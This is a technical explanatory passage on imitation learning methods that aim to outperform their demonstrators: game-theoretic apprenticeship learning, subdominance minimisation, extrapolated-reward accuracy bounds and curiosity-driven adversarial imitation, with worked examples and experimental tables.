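GAIL's discriminator penalises any difference from the demonstrator's behaviour, even an improvement. Restricting which differences it penalises can allow the learner to outperform the demonstrator.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, did this before GAIL existed. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the earlier analysis of rankings. Abbeel and Ng had earlier trained the learner to match the demonstrator's feature totals. Syed and Schapire point out that such a learner can be neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator.

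They assume in addition that a designer knows the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. A bad feature can be turned into a good one by negating it, so all the weights are then zero or positive, and they can be scaled to add up to one. Write μ(π) for the feature totals of the learner's policy and μ_E for the demonstrator's. The learner solves

v* = max over π, min over w:  w · μ(π) − w · μ_E

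The adversary picks the weights w that make the learner look worst relative to the demonstrator, and the learner picks the policy that does best against those weights.

Suppose the demonstrator's feature totals are (0.5, 0.5) and some policy achieves (0.7, 0.6). That policy's advantage is 0.2w₁ + 0.1w₂. Since the weights are non-negative and add up to one, the policy beats the demonstrator by at least 0.1 under every reward the designer considers possible. The adversary reaches this minimum by putting all the weight on the second feature.

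If the signs are unknown, the adversary can choose the weights (−1, 0), under which the same policy scores 0.2 below the demonstrator. The same is true of any other departure from the demonstrator's totals, because if some weights make it an improvement, reversing their signs makes it a loss. The safest policy therefore matches those totals exactly. GAIL is in this position because its discriminator starts with no information about which differences are good.

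A designer who isn't sure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negation. Syed and Schapire note that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, so the learner mimics the demonstrator. Doing it for even one feature removes the guaranteed gain, because the adversary can put all the weight on that feature. A policy that matches the demonstrator on that feature and improves on the others would still do better under most rewards, but its worst-case gain would be zero.

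#### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. It finds the best policy for the current weights.
2. It compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's.
3. It shifts weight towards the features on which the policy compares worst.

The final policy picks one of the policies from all these rounds at random and follows it throughout a run. With high probability, its return is at least

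J(demonstrator) + v* − ε

where ε covers the errors from finite data, imperfect optimisation and features that don't fully capture the reward. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The learner could always copy the demonstrator's feature totals, so v* is never negative. If the designer got the signs right, the learner can therefore do worse than the demonstrator by at most ε. If more of the second feature in the example were actually bad, the policy at (0.7, 0.6) could be worse than the demonstrator by 0.1.

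#### A driver who hits other cars

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulation of a three-lane highway. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each entry in the table gives speed, collisions per second and departures from the road per second.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Matching feature totals | Using known signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver, indifferent to collisions | fast, 1.1, 0 | fast, 1.1, 0 | fast, 0.5, 0 |
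| Bad driver who aims for cars and grass | slow, 2.23, 8.0 | slow, 2.23, 8.0 | medium, 0, 0 |
| None | not applicable | not applicable | medium, 0, 0 |

The learner given the bad driver's demonstrations did far better than the driver, but no better than the learner given no demonstrations. In that case, the improvement came from the designer's knowledge of the features, not from the demonstrations.

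The fast driver's demonstrations made the learner less safe. With no demonstrator, it avoided all collisions by driving at medium speed. After watching the fast driver, it drove fast and had a collision every two seconds. If it had driven more slowly, the adversary could have put all the weight on speed and made it score worse than the demonstrator. Driving fast is a sensible way to avoid doing worse than the demonstrator when the weights are unknown, but it would be a bad result if collisions matter more than speed.

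### Beating each demonstration separately

Beating the average demonstration isn't much of an achievement if many are poor. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compare the learner with each demonstration separately. They describe features as costs, so lower is better, and again assume that the weights are non-negative. If the learner's run has a lower total than a demonstration on every cost, it is better than that demonstration whatever the weights are, even if each demonstrator weights the costs differently.

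Usually, no single run beats every demonstration on every cost. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise *subdominance*, which measures how far the learner is from doing so by a margin. For a learner with costs c_k and a demonstration with costs d_k, one version is

Σ_k max(0, α_k(c_k − d_k) + 1)

The method learns the factors α_k, which set how much each cost counts. Both factors are 1 in the following example, which compares three recordings with a run where a cleaning robot reaches its dock in 10 seconds with 2 bumps.

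| Recording | Seconds | Bumps | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Only B affects training, because the robot already beats A and C by the margin. The very poor recording, C, therefore has no effect, and nobody had to label it as poor. If the robot had to beat only the average, adding C to the other two would make its task much easier, since the average would rise from 10.5 seconds and 3.5 bumps to 17 seconds and 9 bumps.

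Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the learner's average failure rate on new recordings is at most the share of recordings that still affect training. If 40 of 200 recordings still affect training, the learner will on average equal or beat at least 80% of new recordings on every cost, assuming the new recordings come from the same population.

#### People pointing at targets

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people, each of whom moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. The costs measured distance from the target, speed and acceleration, both along the direct line and across it. The learner beat 78% of the test recordings on every cost.

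For comparison, Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function with the maximum-entropy model and then planned the best movement for it, which resembles optimising AIRL's reward without the bonus for randomness. The planned movements beat 50% of the recordings. Removing the slowest recordings from the training data raised this to at most 72%, so a few poor recordings had distorted the cost function. They call behaviour that beats people on every cost "superhuman", which here means only that a program with a known model of the cursor moved the cursor more efficiently than most people did.

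#### From cursors to robots

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* starts from the premise that people often aim for acceptable behaviour rather than the best possible, and uses subdominance as the objective for reinforcement learning. Each data set contains 100 demonstrations. Those for five simulated tasks came from a partially successful policy, and a further set for the lunar lander came from people using a game controller.

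The table gives returns, averaged over three seeds for the learners.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | GAIL | Minimising subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76 | 194 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 112 | 284 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 601 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 968 | 4,293 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, people | 173 | 303 | −254 | 193 |

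The method beat the average demonstration on every data set. It beat the best demonstration only on Cartpole and HalfCheetah, where GAIL also did. On the walker, its return was 74% above the average but less than half that of the best demonstration. The best of 100 demonstrations is hard to beat when their returns vary this much.

GAIL's success on HalfCheetah goes against the averaging argument. Its bonus for long runs can't explain the result, because runs on this task don't end early. Behavioural cloning also beat the average, with a return of 1,283. One possible explanation is that the demonstrator's mistakes varied from run to run and the learners smoothed them out, though the returns alone can't confirm this. That would be another case of taking the most common action.

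On Hopper, GAIL beat demonstrations on every cost 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, yet its return was below the average demonstration's. This may be because the costs are non-negative and add up over a run, so a hopper that falls early can have low totals on all of them. GAIL's survival bonus has the opposite effect of favouring long runs. Even costs with the right signs can reward the wrong behaviour if they omit something important.

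When the costs aren't given, a version of the method learns them from comparisons between acceptable and unacceptable demonstrations. This version raised the return on the walker to 2,592, but the return on the lunar lander fell to −269.

### How accurate an extrapolated reward has to be

T-REX and D-REX don't need anyone to specify features, but their learned reward has to be accurate enough to optimise. Brown and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees success. Write R* for the true reward and R̂ for the learned one, which is a weighted sum of features whose weights have sizes adding up to at most one. The features can be the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. Let e be the largest difference between R* and R̂ in any state. The learner beats the average demonstration if

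J(optimal policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ)

where ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature total between the truly optimal policy and the learner.

The left side is the demonstrator's *shortfall*, the return the average demonstration loses relative to the optimal policy. The right side is an upper bound on the learner's shortfall. The learned reward can be too high for the learner's behaviour and too low for the optimal policy's, each by at most e per step. Over a run, each error adds up to at most e/(1 − γ), which gives the second term. The first term accounts for the difference between the two policies under the learned reward.

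The first term is unnecessary for a learner that optimises the learned reward perfectly. Its return under the learned reward is at least as high as the optimal policy's, so only errors in that reward can make its true return lower. With γ = 0.99, this leaves the following requirements. The last column assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, so returns range from 0 to 100.

| Largest reward error | Demonstrator's shortfall must exceed | Share of the possible range |
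|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100% |

No demonstrator can fall short by more than 100, so an error of 0.5 makes the condition impossible to meet. Assigning a reward of 0.5 to every state would require no learning and give an error of at most 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the learned reward is much more accurate than such a guess in every state.

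The same argument works for the other senses of exceeding the demonstrator if we measure the shortfall from the best demonstration or the best source. Suppose the optimal return is 100, the average demonstration returns 60 and the best returns 90. By the theorem, a learner with a reward error of 0.1 returns at least 80, so it beats the average demonstration but may not beat the best one.

#### Testing the premises

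The condition requires the demonstrator to be far enough from optimal. Poor demonstrations easily satisfy this, but they may also provide less evidence of what good behaviour looks like, which makes the reward harder to learn. Checking the shortfall also requires the optimal return, which is unavailable in imitation learning.

The requirement on the reward is much harder to meet, because e is the largest error in any state, including states that are not in the recordings. In the earlier hypothetical example of a robot arm rewarded for rotating, the error reached 10 per step at speeds that were not in the recordings. With γ = 0.99, an error of that size allows a shortfall of 2,000.

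The error also depends on the scale of the reward, which rankings do not determine. A learned reward that is exactly half the true one leads to the same best policy but can have a large error. If runs never end early, this does not matter, because the theorem also holds for rescaled or shifted versions of the learned reward, so its condition can use the version with the smallest error.

Optimisation can also fail, as it did on HalfCheetah in one of Tien and colleagues' experiments. Brown and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can make ε_Φ small if the learned reward is perfect. If the reward is imperfect, better optimisation may increase ε_Φ, because ε_Φ compares the learner with the optimal policy under the true reward, not the learned one. For example, if the learned reward favours driving past the dock, a robot that gets better at doing so moves further from the optimal policy.

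The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a learned reward gives −1 for falling down the stairs and the true reward is −100, the error is 99, but a robot with a safe route to the dock avoids the stairs under either reward. T-REX and D-REX beat their best demonstrations on most tasks, although nobody showed that their learned rewards met the condition. Those results are evidence that reward errors often occur where they do little harm. The theorem explains why success on one task doesn't ensure success on another.

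The theorem compares only the states that the learner and demonstrator visit, so the two don't need to have the same body. Brown and colleagues note that a learner whose actions suit the task better could find a more efficient policy. For example, an owner may know a good route but steer a robot clumsily by remote control. If the robot controlled its own wheels, it could exceed the owner by following the same route more precisely.

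### Rewarding exploration

A learner can also receive a reward for leaving the demonstrated behaviour. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine this with adversarial imitation in a method called ILDE (imitation learning with double exploration). Its reward has three parts:

- The *imitation reward* comes from a discriminator, as in GAIL. ILDE uses a variant called VAIL, which limits how much information the discriminator receives.
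- The *curiosity reward* comes from a model trained on the demonstrations to predict the next state. The learner earns more where the prediction is wrong, which tends to happen where its behaviour differs from the recordings.
- The *exploration bonus* is higher for states that differ from the other states the learner has recently visited.

The model behind the curiosity reward stays fixed during training, whereas the discriminator and the exploration bonus change with the learner's behaviour.

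#### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues analyse a learner that tries to minimise

(worst-case gap between the demonstrator's return and the learner's) − λ · (the learner's total curiosity reward)

where λ sets the importance of curiosity. They prove that the learner's average loss approaches the lowest possible value as it practises. Apart from an error due to having few demonstrations, the excess shrinks with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes about eight times as many.

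This guarantee doesn't show that the learner exceeds the demonstrator. The lowest loss is the best trade-off between imitation and curiosity, and Zhao and colleagues only conjecture that it leads to a higher true return. They also state that their analysis doesn't directly apply to the version of ILDE they tested.

In fact, the objective treats improvement and decline alike. The adversary may choose any reward in a class that also contains the negative of each reward, which is the case of unknown signs. Without curiosity, the best policy is therefore the demonstrator's own. With it, the best policy can leave the demonstrator's only if the extra curiosity reward pays for the extra gap. If the true reward belongs to the class, the learner's true return at the optimum can differ from the demonstrator's by at most

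λ · (learner's curiosity reward − demonstrator's curiosity reward)

in either direction. If λ is 0.1 and the learner collects 50 more units of curiosity reward, its true return may be up to 5 higher or up to 5 lower. Curiosity gives the learner room to move away from the demonstrator, but nothing in the objective makes it move towards a higher return.

#### Where the Atari gains came from

Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games with very little data. The demonstrator was an agent trained on the true score. Each recording of its play stopped when it first lost a life, and the learner received only a tenth of that recording. The table shows the results of removing parts of the reward. Scores are averages over ten seeds, relative to the demonstrator's score on each game.

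| Reward | Average score relative to demonstrator | Games above demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (VAIL) | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration bonus | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration bonus | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity only (the earlier method GIRIL) | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Every version with curiosity scored several times as high as the demonstrator on average, and both versions without it scored lower than the demonstrator. The imitation reward contributed little. Removing it from ILDE lowered the average from 5.33 to 4.71, and much of that difference came from Q*bert, where an agent rewarded only for survival also scored very highly in the D-REX experiments. Without Q*bert, the averages are about 4.1 and 4.0.

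The claim that ILDE beats the demonstrator on all six games is also weaker than it looks. On Star Gunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 and the demonstrator 22,495, but ILDE's score had a standard deviation of 38,557 across the ten seeds, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The curiosity model still learns from the demonstrations, but only as a record of what is familiar. It rewards the learner for reaching states that are unfamiliar from the demonstrations, whether or not the demonstrator would have wanted to reach them. Training the curiosity model on recordings of random play instead could show how much the demonstrations contribute. If the scores stayed high, most of the gain would come from seeking novelty and very little from the demonstrator's skill.

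Novelty is a useful goal in many Atari games because a player who makes progress sees new screens, while a player who loses a life often returns to a familiar one. The results on simulated robots were more modest. On Hopper, ILDE's return was 1,878, compared with 1,447 for curiosity alone and 1,264 for imitation alone. On the walker, ILDE and curiosity alone were almost equal, at 998 and 997. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their curiosity reward suits tasks in which the true reward favours novelty, and they acknowledge that ILDE's gains depend partly on this match, not only on inferring the demonstrator's intent.

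The cleaning robot's task doesn't have this property. Its owner's recordings show it travelling to the dock and charging, so a model trained on them would predict those steps well, and the curiosity reward for them would be small. None of the recordings shows the robot falling down the stairs, so the curiosity reward could well be highest for falling.
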